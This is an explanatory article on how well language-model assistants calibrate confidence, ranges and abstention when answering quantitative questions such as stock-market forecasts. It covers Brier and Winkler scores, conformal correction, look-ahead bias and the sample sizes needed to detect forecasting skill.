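# Calibrated confidence and abstention in language-model answers to quantitative questions

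## Base rates, calibration and abstention: the basic ideas

Many people ask language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for numbers and forecasts, including the size of a population, the odds that a treatment works, or the direction of a share price. The assistants answer in ordinary prose, which conveys a degree of confidence in the claim whether or not they state it openly. Researchers who study calibration examine whether that confidence matches how often such claims turn out to be true. Their vocabulary comes largely from weather forecasting and statistics, and the question "Will the stock market be higher a month from now?" is enough to introduce most of it.

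An assistant asked whether the stock market will rise next month could confidently say yes. It could say that a rise is somewhat more likely than a fall, because the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, rose in 58.6% of months in the twentieth century. Or it could say that it does not discuss markets.

The confident yes is a *directional claim*, a statement that a quantity will rise or fall, or that one option will do better than another. It may well come true, but the person asking cannot tell whether the assistant has grounds for 99% confidence or 55%, and those would justify very different decisions about next month's rent.

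The reply with the percentage rests on a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined set of past cases, called the *reference class*. Here the reference class is the months from January 1900 to December 2000, and *Selection of future events from a time series* gives the share of those months in which the Dow's monthly average rose. This differs slightly from the question, because the base rate compares monthly averages, while the person asked about the change from today to a day next month.

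Other reference classes give different base rates. According to the brokerage E*TRADE, the S&P 500, a broader American index, rose in 49 of the 69 Aprils from 1957 to 2025, or 71%. It rose in 39 of the 69 Julys, or 56.5%, but that combines 47% of the Julys before 2006 with 16 of the 20 since, or 80%. According to A Wealth of Common Sense's *The Ups and the Downs of the Stock Market* (2026), 73 of the last 99 calendar years will have ended higher if the gains of 2026 hold. These counts are all valid, but they range from 47% to 80%, so a base rate conveys little without its reference class.

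The reply that the assistant does not discuss markets is a *refusal*, meaning that the assistant declines because a rule or policy forbids the answer, whatever the evidence. *Abstention* means declining to make a claim because the grounds for it are missing. If the person had asked about shares in a company that the assistant could not identify, it would have had no past cases to count, and saying so would have been abstention. The person gets no forecast in either case, but after an abstention they at least know that no usable frequency was available. A refusal leaves them knowing only about the assistant's rules, even though a good count existed in the market example. There is some evidence that whether language models abstain depends on their confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a confidence measure computed from the models'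 own answer probabilities predicted when they would abstain, and that the confidence they stated in words added some further information. When an assistant ought to abstain is a separate question, which depends on how bad a wrong answer would be.

### Two meanings of "confidence"

In ordinary speech, "confidence" can mean the probability of a claim or the amount of good data behind that probability. Brier (1950) used the word in the first sense in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, describing a perfect forecast as one that gives the right outcome "a probability of unity or 100 percent confidence". Here, *stated probability* means the chance that an assistant gives for a claim, as a number or in words such as "probably", and *evidence strength* means the quality and quantity of the data behind it.

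A probability and the strength of the evidence for it vary separately. A fair coin's 50% chance of landing heads is a middling probability backed by very strong evidence. Two estimates can also be equal but rest on different amounts of evidence. If one index has risen in 14 of the 25 months on record and another in 672 of 1,200, both base rates are 56%. Assuming the months are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way for the short record and about 3 for the long one. Only the short record is therefore compatible with an index that falls more often than it rises. An assistant that answers "56%" in both cases reports both frequencies correctly but doesn't indicate how far to trust them.

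The strength of evidence depends on how many past cases there are and how closely they resemble the one in question. Twelve hundred months of data from an American stock index are weak evidence about a stock exchange that opened last year, because the new exchange may behave differently.

### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It is a property of a set of answers, not of a single one. An assistant that gives the market a 70% chance of rising is not miscalibrated just because the market then falls, but it is if it makes that forecast a hundred times and the market rises only fifty times. Brier's paper contains an early example of miscalibration. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained more often when the stated probability of rain was higher, but only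 half the time when forecasters put that probability at 80% or more.

The *Brier score*, from the same paper, puts a number on such errors. Code each outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, square it, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so the original version runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice today's value.)

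Take an event that happens 56% of the time, close to the long record for July, and an assistant that gives the same probability on every occasion. If it says 56%, its squared error is (1 − 0.56)² = 0.1936 when the event happens and 0.56² = 0.3136 when it does not. Weighting these by 0.56 and 0.44 gives an average of 0.246. The same arithmetic for other stated probabilities gives:

| Stated probability | Squared error if the event happens | Squared error if it does not | Average score |
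|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 56% | 0.194 | 0.314 | 0.246 |
| 80% | 0.040 | 0.640 | 0.304 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.440 |

An assistant that always says 80% does worse than one that always says 50%, even though 80% is on the correct side of one half. An assistant could plausibly say 80% and cite a source, because the S&P 500 rose in 80% of the last 20 Julys, but it would still score 0.304 if the longer record is the better guide. Saying the base rate instead of 50% improves the score by 0.0036, while saying 80% instead of the base rate worsens it by 0.0576, sixteen times as much.

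Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², where lower is better. The first term reflects how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, and it grows with the square of the difference between them. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can never expect a better score by stating something other than what they believe. They call it strictly proper, as the Brier score is, if every other statement has a worse expected score.

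Some natural-looking alternatives to the Brier score do not reward honest probabilities. If the score were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, without the squaring, an honest forecast of 56% for the 56% event would average 0.493 and a forecast of 100% would average 0.440. Lower scores are better, so forecasters would gain by exaggerating. *Directional accuracy*, the share of calls that point the right way, treats 51% and 99% as the same call, so forecasters have no incentive to state the honest one. Brier had such problems in mind, having watched weather forecasters choose between ignoring the verification system and "playing the system". Under Brier's score, a forecaster with no skill does best by stating the long-run frequency and does worse by calling the likelier outcome every time.

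Propriety only makes it worthwhile to report a belief truthfully. If the belief is mistaken, the truthful report scores badly too.

### Telling cases apart

An assistant that always gave a 56% chance of the market rising in the coming month would be perfectly calibrated if the market did rise in 56% of months. But its forecasts would not help anyone identify the months when a fall was more likely. Similarly, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question has a calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency) of zero, even though its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Such a model lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that turn out true than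 to those that do not.

The Brier score does reflect the difference. Suppose that months come in two equally common kinds, one with a 70% chance of a rise and one with a 42% chance. The overall rate is still 56%. An assistant that recognises the two kinds and gives 70% or 42% is no better calibrated than one that always gives 56%, but it scores 0.227 instead of 0.246. Forecasters split the Brier score into three terms: a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for separating cases, called *resolution*, and the unpredictability of the events themselves. The gap in this example comes entirely from resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models. Three ways of measuring a model's confidence had calibration errors of about 0.04, with no statistically clear difference between them, but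 one had more than twice the resolution of the confidence the model stated in words.

The unpredictability term is also a reason not to compare Brier scores across different sets of questions. If an event happens 5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 5% scores 0.048, which is far below 0.246 but doesn't reflect any more skill.

A common measure of discrimination alone is the AUC, or AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen case that came true received a higher figure than a randomly chosen case that did not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. The AUC ignores the level of the figures, so an assistant that gave a 99% chance of a rise to every month that rose and 98% to every month that fell would have an AUC of 1, despite being extremely overconfident about the months that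 fell. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses examples of this sort to argue that calibration and discrimination are logically independent and that an evaluation needs both.

A model can be well calibrated over a whole set of questions but badly calibrated on some groups within it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a model with a calibration error of 0.045 overall and 0.312 on requests about dates and times. The measure tends to overstate error in small groups, which explains part of that gap but probably not most of it.

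Discrimination is hard to achieve when forecasting market returns. Brou and Luger (2026), in *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns*, tested monthly forecasts of the S&P 500's return above the risk-free rate over 487 months ending in December 2021. Their benchmark, the historical average, predicted a positive return every month, so a trader who followed it would have held shares throughout. Linear regressions on up to eight economic variables all had larger squared errors than this benchmark. Models that handled the size and direction of returns separately beat it when they used five or fewer variables, so returns are at least slightly predictable. Brou and Luger attribute the limited success of return forecasting largely to the difficulty of predicting the sign.

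High directional accuracy can hide this difficulty. The stock-prediction model in *A Hybrid LSTM-XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction* (2026) predicted the direction correctly more often at longer forecast horizons. A rule that always predicted a rise also became more accurate at longer horizons, because the sample came from a long bull market, and the model did not outperform that rule at any horizon.

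### Ranges and unanswered questions

An assistant can express uncertainty about a quantity as a range. *Interval coverage* is the share of a model's ranges that contain the true value. Ranges labelled 90% should contain it about nine times in ten. A model can reach the right coverage with ranges too wide to be useful, just as a constant forecast can be calibrated but uninformative.

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) compared two imaginary weather forecasters using 10,000 simulated outcomes. One knew the current state of the weather, while the other, the "climatological" forecaster, gave the long-run distribution every time. A standard calibration check, which looks at where each outcome falls within the forecast distribution, did not distinguish between them. The informed forecaster's 90% range was about 3.3 units wide and the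 climatological forecaster's about 4.7, but both ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated.

Evaluating a model that may abstain requires both its accuracy and its *answer rate*, the share of questions it answers. (Much of the literature also calls this "coverage", which is easily confused with the coverage of intervals.) A model that answers 40 questions out of 100 and gets 36 right has an accuracy of 90%. A model that answers all 100 and gets 75 right has an accuracy of only 75%, but it gives more than twice as many correct answers, along with 25 wrong ones instead of 4. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

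The usual way to move between these positions is to set a *confidence threshold* and have the model answer only when its probability of being right is above it. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate, but it improves accuracy only if the model can discriminate between answers that are likely to be right and answers that are likely to be wrong. A model with the same confidence in every answer will answer either all the questions or none.

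### Where an assistant's number comes from

An assistant can recall a figure such as 58.6% from its training text, calculate it from data, retrieve it through a search engine or database, or invent it, and the figure looks the same to the reader in each case. Invention is possible because a language model writes by predicting likely continuations, and a plausible percentage can be a likely continuation even if nobody measured it. Retrieval can supply a source for the reader to check, and calculation can supply working. Recall and invention supply neither, and the model's confidence may not distinguish them well. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated before and after answering. In mathematics, the AUC of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.500, which is chance level, to 0.791 after it worked through the problem. The gains across models were modest for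 factual recall, perhaps because recalling a fact involves no working that could expose a mistake.

Recall also spoils tests of forecasting. A model whose training data include last year's prices can "predict" last year's market without skill, an error known as *look-ahead bias*. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) deals with this by using dated versions of forecasting models, and compares them with a historical average computed only from returns known on the day of the forecast.

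## Measuring and correcting a model's uncertainty about numbers

Researchers test a model's numerical confidence with questions that have checkable answers the model is unlikely to have memorised. They ask for a range at a stated confidence level, such as 90%, or for the probability of an event, such as a rise in a share price. Then they count how many ranges contain the true value, or compute the Brier score of the probabilities, and compare the result with that of a simple statistical rule on the same questions.

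Since coverage alone does not penalise overly wide ranges, many studies add the *Winkler score*, which penalises both width and misses. For a range from *L* to *U* that should contain the true value with probability 1 − α, the score is the width, *U* − *L*, plus 2/α times the distance by which the true value falls outside the range. Lower scores are better. For example, an 80% range (α = 0.2) for next month's return that runs from −5% to 7% is 12 points wide. If the return turns out to be −8%, the range misses by 3 points and scores 12 + 10 × 3 = 42. A range from −10% to 12% would have contained the return and scored 22, its width.

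Like the Brier score, the interval score rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Lowering the bottom of the range by one point adds one point to the penalty for width, but removes up to 2/α points of penalty when the truth lies below the range. The wider range therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of such a miss is above α/2, which is 10% for an 80% range.

A coverage figure can be hard to interpret without a statistical baseline. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models to predict ranges for how well various algorithms would perform. Random guessing achieved 36.5% coverage, compared with 15.4% for GPT-5 and 13.0% for Gemini 3. Only Claude, at 39.4%, did better than random guessing, and the difference could be due to chance.

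### Ranges that are too narrow

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, built a test called FermiEval from 1,000 Science Olympiad Fermi questions, half for calibration and half for testing. Fermi questions call for a rough order of magnitude, such as the number of pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models gave their ranges as whole powers of ten. The commercial models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok, all inexpensive and from 2024 and 2025.

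The models' 99% confidence ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time on average. Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed how often the ranges contained the answer. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95%, and 64% for 99%.

Epstein and colleagues propose a *perception tunnel* hypothesis. In this hypothesis, a model's knowledge and reasoning imply a full probability distribution for the answer, but on each query the model works from only a slice of that distribution and treats it as the whole. The slice always contains the same share of the probability, β, but its position varies at random. A 90% range therefore covers 90% of the slice, or 0.9β of the full distribution, and no range can cover more than β. If β were 0.65, 90% ranges would contain the true answer 58.5% of the time and 99% ranges 64.4%, which is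 close to the flat pattern in the data.

The hypothesis suggests a remedy: asking the same question many times. For a 90% range, the user would take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. With β at 0.65, the lower ends would be spread evenly between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of the full distribution, so the point 5% of the way along that spread is exactly the 5th percentile. But this proof assumes that the tunnel exists, and coverage would also stay flat if models wrote ranges of a customary width regardless of the percentage in the prompt. Asking repeatedly also cannot correct a full distribution that is wrong.

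There is some evidence that written ranges omit uncertainty that the model represents. For GPT-4o-mini, Epstein and colleagues also built ranges from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible exponent as its next piece of text. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% for the three levels. But at the 90% level, the Winkler score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3, so the gain in coverage did not make up for the wider ranges.

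Larger and newer models do better on some tasks, but their ranges are still too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 11 models 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models could search about 320,000 earlier articles. No model's 90% ranges contained the correct answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while the figure for DeepSeek v3.2 was 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than earlier ones from the same company.

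Qin and Andriushchenko also found that most models' ranges contained the correct answer more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. When the prompt asked for a range without naming a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2%. People rarely specify a confidence level when they ask an assistant for an estimate, so the ranges they see are probably narrower than the benchmark's main results suggest.

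Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) reported much worse results in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 400 population statistics about personality, health and jobs. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.2. More reasoning effort widened the ranges but did not significantly improve coverage across the models as a group. By contrast, in Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, extra effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, though it had little effect on GPT-5.1's.

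The wording of the questions may partly explain Hobor and colleagues' result. Some prompts asked for a percentage and its "95% confidence interval", which in a survey report usually means the sampling error. A model could have given a plausible sampling error without accounting for its own uncertainty about the percentage. Coverage also counts only the questions a model answers, so a model can improve its coverage by skipping hard ones. Scoring those abstentions requires a separate rule.

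Models are better calibrated when the reference class is obvious and its frequencies are public. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a person's sex and current age, then asked them to guess the age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chance came from American life tables. Five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stated 53.5% on average, against a true figure of 54.2%. Six chat models stated 66.5% on average, against 52.8%. The models as a whole were overconfident at the one-year margin, stating 34.2% when the true chance was 9.6%.

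Evidence from late 2026 shows that overconfidence has persisted in stronger models, although the evidence comes from mathematics rather than questions about quantities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its stated chances were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures it did settle. Selecting conjectures this way probably made the overconfidence look worse, since the problems a model considers itself most likely to solve will include many whose chances it has overestimated.

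### Correcting the ranges

If a model's ranges are too narrow in a consistent way, a user can measure the shortfall on old questions and widen the ranges for new ones. *Split-conformal prediction* does this without any assumption about why the model is wrong. Suppose a user wants 90% ranges and has 99 calibration questions with known answers. The procedure that Epstein and colleagues used has four steps:

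1. Ask the model for a 90% range on each of the 99 questions.
2. Score each range by how far the true answer lies beyond its nearer end. If the range is 10³ to 10⁵ and the answer is 10⁷, the score is 2, counting in powers of ten. If the answer is 10⁴, inside the range, the score is −1.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 90th smallest. (If this figure is not a whole number, round it up.)
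4. Extend both ends of every new range by that score. If it is 2, a new range of 10³ to 10⁵ becomes 10¹ to 10⁷. If it is negative, the ranges shrink.

The guarantee depends on the new question resembling the 99 calibration questions. If it does, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, and in that case the widened range contains the answer. A 99% target requires at least 99 calibration questions. With exactly 99, the method uses the largest score, and with fewer it cannot give a finite range.

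In FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the target for all the models. The average Winkler score for the three commercial models fell from 293 to 119 at the 99% level and from 29 to 22 at the 90% level. The corrected ranges were therefore more often right and more useful.

Adding the same amount to every range works for powers of ten but makes little sense for a mixture of percentages and salaries. Hobor and colleagues instead widened each range in proportion to its original width, which brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. Their calibration sets were small, with at most 30 answers for each model, effort level and dataset. At a 95% target, the correction for a set of that size is always based on its largest score, so a single very bad miss determines how much every range is widened.

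Conformal prediction also requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probabilities would be the same in any order. A random split of one collection of Fermi questions meets this condition, but market data may not, because calm and turbulent months tend to come in runs. If the calibration months were all calm, the correction will be too small when a crisis begins, because the next month's score is much more likely to be among the largest than it would be if the months were exchangeable.

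*Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a paper on forecasting power cuts, describes the overall guarantee as weak when new cases differ from the calibration cases in a known way. One response is to calibrate each class of case separately, but each class then needs enough data. For example, a user who separated calm months from crises would have few crises to calibrate on.

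Average coverage can hide periods in which the predicted ranges miss most outcomes. If ranges contain the outcome 98% of the time in nine periods of equal length and 18% of the time in the tenth, their average coverage is still 90%. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) therefore computes coverage over moving windows of 100 time steps and measures how far each window's coverage is from the target.

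### What a model's estimate is worth

Correcting a range does not show whether the estimate inside it was good. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measured the quality of a model's estimates by how many real records a person would need to do as well. The benchmark contains 178 statistics, with 43 from salary data, 61 from company-funding data and 74 from an American health survey. Most are averages for unusual groups, such as the average funding of non-technology companies outside the United States with more than ten employees. Renda and colleagues chose the conditions that define these groups at random so that few of the answers would appear in published text.

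The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and two versions of Llama, all from 2024 and 2025. Each model gave its estimate as a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true value before anyone looks at the data. The baseline started with almost no information and used five records drawn at random from the group in question. Most of the models were no better than this baseline in average error, and some were significantly worse.

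A prior of that quality can still be useful in combination with data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed records and gives a *posterior*, a distribution that reflects both. If a prior carries as much information as five records, then adding it to five real ones is like having ten, which reduces the typical error by about 29%. Adding it to thirty records reduces the error by only about 7%. Renda and colleagues tested this with o4-mini, comparing its prior, and the combination of prior and records, with the records alone:

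| Data | Number of records | Prior closer than records | Combination closer than records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 5 | 37.0% | 71.4% |
| Salaries | 30 | 8.7% | 70.5% |
| Company funding | 5 | 50.8% | 69.6% |
| Company funding | 30 | 50.8% | 81.6% |
| Health | 5 | 74.3% | 70.4% |
| Health | 30 | 37.8% | 50.4% |

As expected, the benefit of the prior almost disappears at thirty records in the health results. It persists in the funding results, possibly because a few companies raise such enormous sums that the average of even thirty records is unstable without a sensible prior. The salary results have the clearest practical implication, which is that an assistant able to retrieve thirty relevant records should not rely on the model's memory alone.

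The spread of the models' prior distributions was a poor guide to their accuracy. Narrower distributions tended to be more accurate in the health data, but not reliably for salaries or company funding. All the models also tended to overestimate, with more than a quarter of the true values falling in the lowest quarter of their distributions. Changing the temperature (the randomness of the model's output), the reasoning effort, the system prompt or the way of asking for the distribution made little difference.

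### Forecasts of stock returns

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of ranges in finance. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4o, the model they used, but the design is still a good example of a test against a simple baseline. They picked 100 random months between 1926 and 2023 and 100 stocks for each month. For each stock, they gave the model five to ten years of monthly returns, without the company's name, and asked for the next month's expected return and an 80% range.

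GPT-4o's ranges contained the actual return in 76.9% of the 9,959 usable cases. Ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the same historical returns, a simple spreadsheet calculation, would have contained it in 79.0%. GPT-4o's ranges averaged 23.4 percentage points in width and the historical ones 25.5. GPT-4o was therefore fairly well calibrated, but the simple method was slightly better calibrated.

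GPT-4o's forecasts were too high on average. They averaged a return of 2.2% a month, while the past returns it was given averaged 1.4% and the returns that followed averaged about 1.1%. Compounded over a year, 2.2% a month comes to about 30% and 1.4% to about 18%. Fewer than one forecast in 200 was negative. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that, in economic theory, expected returns should not be below zero.

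In a separate task, GPT-4o ranked ten stocks by their likely return over the following week, using the previous 12 weeks of returns. It gave most weight to the latest week and favoured stocks that had just risen, although these tended to do worse afterwards. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found similar extrapolation in forecasts of monthly returns and tries to reduce it by further training.

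The model's stated confidence in its rankings of ten stocks averaged 0.73, and adjusting the forecasts for that confidence did not make them more accurate. The prompt asked only how confident the model was about the ranking, so it is unclear what event the 0.73 referred to. It is very unlikely to be the chance of getting the whole order right, because ten stocks can finish in more than 3.6 million orders. Without a defined event, the stated confidence can't be checked for calibration. Higher confidence could still have gone with better rankings, but there was no sign that it did.

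In *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026) found a similar weakness in two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The models read news about Nasdaq-100 companies and predicted whether each share would rise or fall in the next session. No measure of confidence, whether stated in words or computed from the models' output probabilities, was much help in identifying the correct predictions.

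Singh and Rezaeimanesh also show that if a user keeps only the most confident fraction φ of calls, accuracy rises by at most √(*R*(1 − φ)/φ), where *R* is the resolution, the variance of the true hit rate across confidence levels. If the hit rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, keeping the most confident fifth of calls raises accuracy by at most 0.02 × √4, or 4 percentage points. Recalibration that changes the scores but not their order cannot raise this limit.

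People's own calibration is a low standard to compare models against. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market from company executives over ten years. The actual return fell within the executives' 80% ranges only 36% of the time, and their calibration was worst when uncertainty was high. The ten years included the financial crisis, but executives also substantially underestimated the spread of returns in calmer periods, according to *Overconfident CFOs*, a McGraw Hill textbook note on the survey.

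*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a later analysis of the survey, covered 14,800 forecasts by chief financial officers over 12 years. The central forecasts were unbiased, unlike GPT-4o's, but the ranges were far too narrow. The officers widened their ranges considerably after a miss, but not enough to become calibrated. Boutros and colleagues attribute this insufficient widening to the officers' strong original convictions, which led them to learn too little from each miss.

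GPT-4o's 76.9% is not directly comparable with the executives' 36%. The model forecast single stocks one month ahead with a table of past returns in the prompt, whereas the executives forecast the whole market in a survey that did not include such a table. The comparison suggests that having the historical distribution at hand helps a great deal, but not that a language model without it would outperform an executive.

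### Look-ahead bias

Look-ahead bias can be extreme for well-publicised events. In July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date of that rise, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If the same model were shown the Kodak headline, a correct forecast would be weak evidence of its skill.

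Gao and colleagues turned this query into a general test. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the combined probability of "up" and "down" measures how strongly it appears to recall the outcome. This probability was well above zero for dates within the training period and almost zero for dates after the training data ended in December 2023. The researchers also checked whether the model's forecasts from news headlines were more accurate where apparent recall was higher. Each step up in the forecast was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When apparent recall was one standard deviation higher, this difference grew by 0.067 points, or about a third.

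This pattern is strong evidence of look-ahead bias but may not be conclusive. Dramatic events are easier to recall, but their headlines might also be more informative to a model with no memory of what followed. The extra accuracy disappeared in data from 2024, as we would expect if look-ahead bias caused it. But recall was close to zero throughout that year, so there was little variation to use in estimating its effect.

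All the ways of preventing look-ahead bias have drawbacks. Removing company names, as Chen and colleagues did, takes away the most obvious cue but may leave others. Testing only on events after the training data end solves the problem, but leaves only a short test period for any recent model. Training a model only on dated text is expensive, and the results apply only to that model.

The *FinBench* benchmark (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) tests share-price forecasts made at 9:30, 12:30 or 15:30, with only earlier prices and news in the prompt. The model gives the probability that the price will be higher at 15:55 and an 80% range for the return. The benchmark uses the Brier score for the probability and the Winkler score for the range. The baselines are a coin flip, the share's recent frequency of rises (over the last 60 days, for example) and a rule that follows short-term momentum. Restricting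 the prompt does not remove what a model learned in training, so the test dates must also fall after its training data ends.

So far FinBench is mainly a specification. Ghosh and Devarakonda report a pilot of 33 forecasts by six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, for Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia on 15 January 2025. GPT-4o got the direction right in all nine of its forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.100. They also report a coverage of 0.83 for models that made only three forecasts each. This cannot be a share of hits, because with three forecasts that share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. They present the pilot as a check that the software works and draw no conclusions about which model is better.

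### How many forecasts a test needs

GPT-4o's nine correct calls are weaker evidence of skill than nine independent calls would be, because they covered only three shares on one day, and the three forecasts for each share all ended at the same 15:55 price. Random guessing would get nine independent calls right once in 512 attempts. If each share's three calls were always all right or all wrong, the nine calls would amount to three, and random guessing would get those right once in eight attempts.

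Even with independent calls, a small amount of skill takes a long time to detect. Suppose a model is right 55% of the time and a researcher wants to distinguish it from a coin. The usual standard is a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting the skill if it is real. The number of calls required is approximately

((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780.

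The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. The denominator is the difference between the two hit rates, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of calls required. That number is about 190 for a model that is right 60% of the time and about 4,900 for one that is right 52% of the time.

Calls on different shares on the same day are rarely independent, because most shares respond to the same news. If a test includes *m* calls a day and any two results have a correlation of ρ, the researcher needs about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many calls as if the results were independent. With 20 shares a day and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, and the 780 calls become about 5,200. The correlation depends on the market and on the calls themselves, and is higher when the model predicts a rise for every share than when its predictions are mixed.

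Correlation also affects the larger studies. Singh and Rezaeimanesh's main test contains 31,888 combinations of company and day, but only 505 trading sessions. They allow for this by resampling blocks of consecutive days when they estimate the uncertainty of their main results. Chen and colleagues' 9,959 cases come from only 100 months. If those cases were independent, the margin of error on the 76.9% coverage would be about 0.8 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.1 between hits in the same month, it would be about 2.7 points, nearly as large as the shortfall from 80%. The executives' forecasts are even more concentrated, since ten years contain only about ten separate one-year returns.

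Because the market usually rises, a model's accuracy in predicting its direction should be compared with the base rate of rises rather than with a coin flip. That base rate is 58.6% for the Dow, so a model that was right 55% of the time would do worse than a rule that always predicted a rise. With one prediction a month, it would take 65 years to demonstrate even 55% accuracy.

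## Finding a base rate, and telling when there is none

The Dow's 58.6% is a convenient benchmark because someone has already counted its monthly rises. For most questions, an assistant has to find a suitable count or make one from data. The work has five steps:

1. State the outcome and the horizon so exactly that two people with the same records would count the same cases.
2. List several reference classes that the case belongs to.
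3. Count how often the outcome occurred in each class.
4. Check the data for faults that would bias the count.
5. Choose one of the classes or combine them.

The wording in step 1 can change the answer several-fold. Suppose someone asks how likely American shares are to "lose money" over ten years. *10% Returns in the Stock Market*, from A Wealth of Common Sense, reports a loss in 4% of ten-year periods since 1926. After inflation the figure is 13%, according to Of Dollars and Data's *A Century of U.S. Stock Returns*. Some investors would also count it as a loss if shares earned less than short-term government debt (Treasury bills). The CFA Institute describes simulations in which shares earned less than the bills in 15.6% of ten-year periods. Much of the gap between these figures probably comes from the definition of a loss, though the data and methods also differ somewhat.

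### The outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made an early argument for starting a forecast from past cases. They divided a forecaster's information into two kinds. *Singular* information describes the case itself, such as the plot and author of a new novel. *Distributional* information describes how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. They concluded that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

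The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but if there are ten independent problems, each with a 5% chance of causing a delay, the chance of at least one delay is about 40%. Planners who think through the project part by part tend to miss this. If they instead look up how long similar projects took, those times already include delays, so the planners don't have to foresee which ones will occur.

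*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls the part-by-part approach the *inside view*. People now call the alternative, forecasting from a class of similar past cases, the *outside view* or *reference class forecasting*. According to LessWrong, people have since applied "outside view" to other things too, but the original sense is the useful one here.

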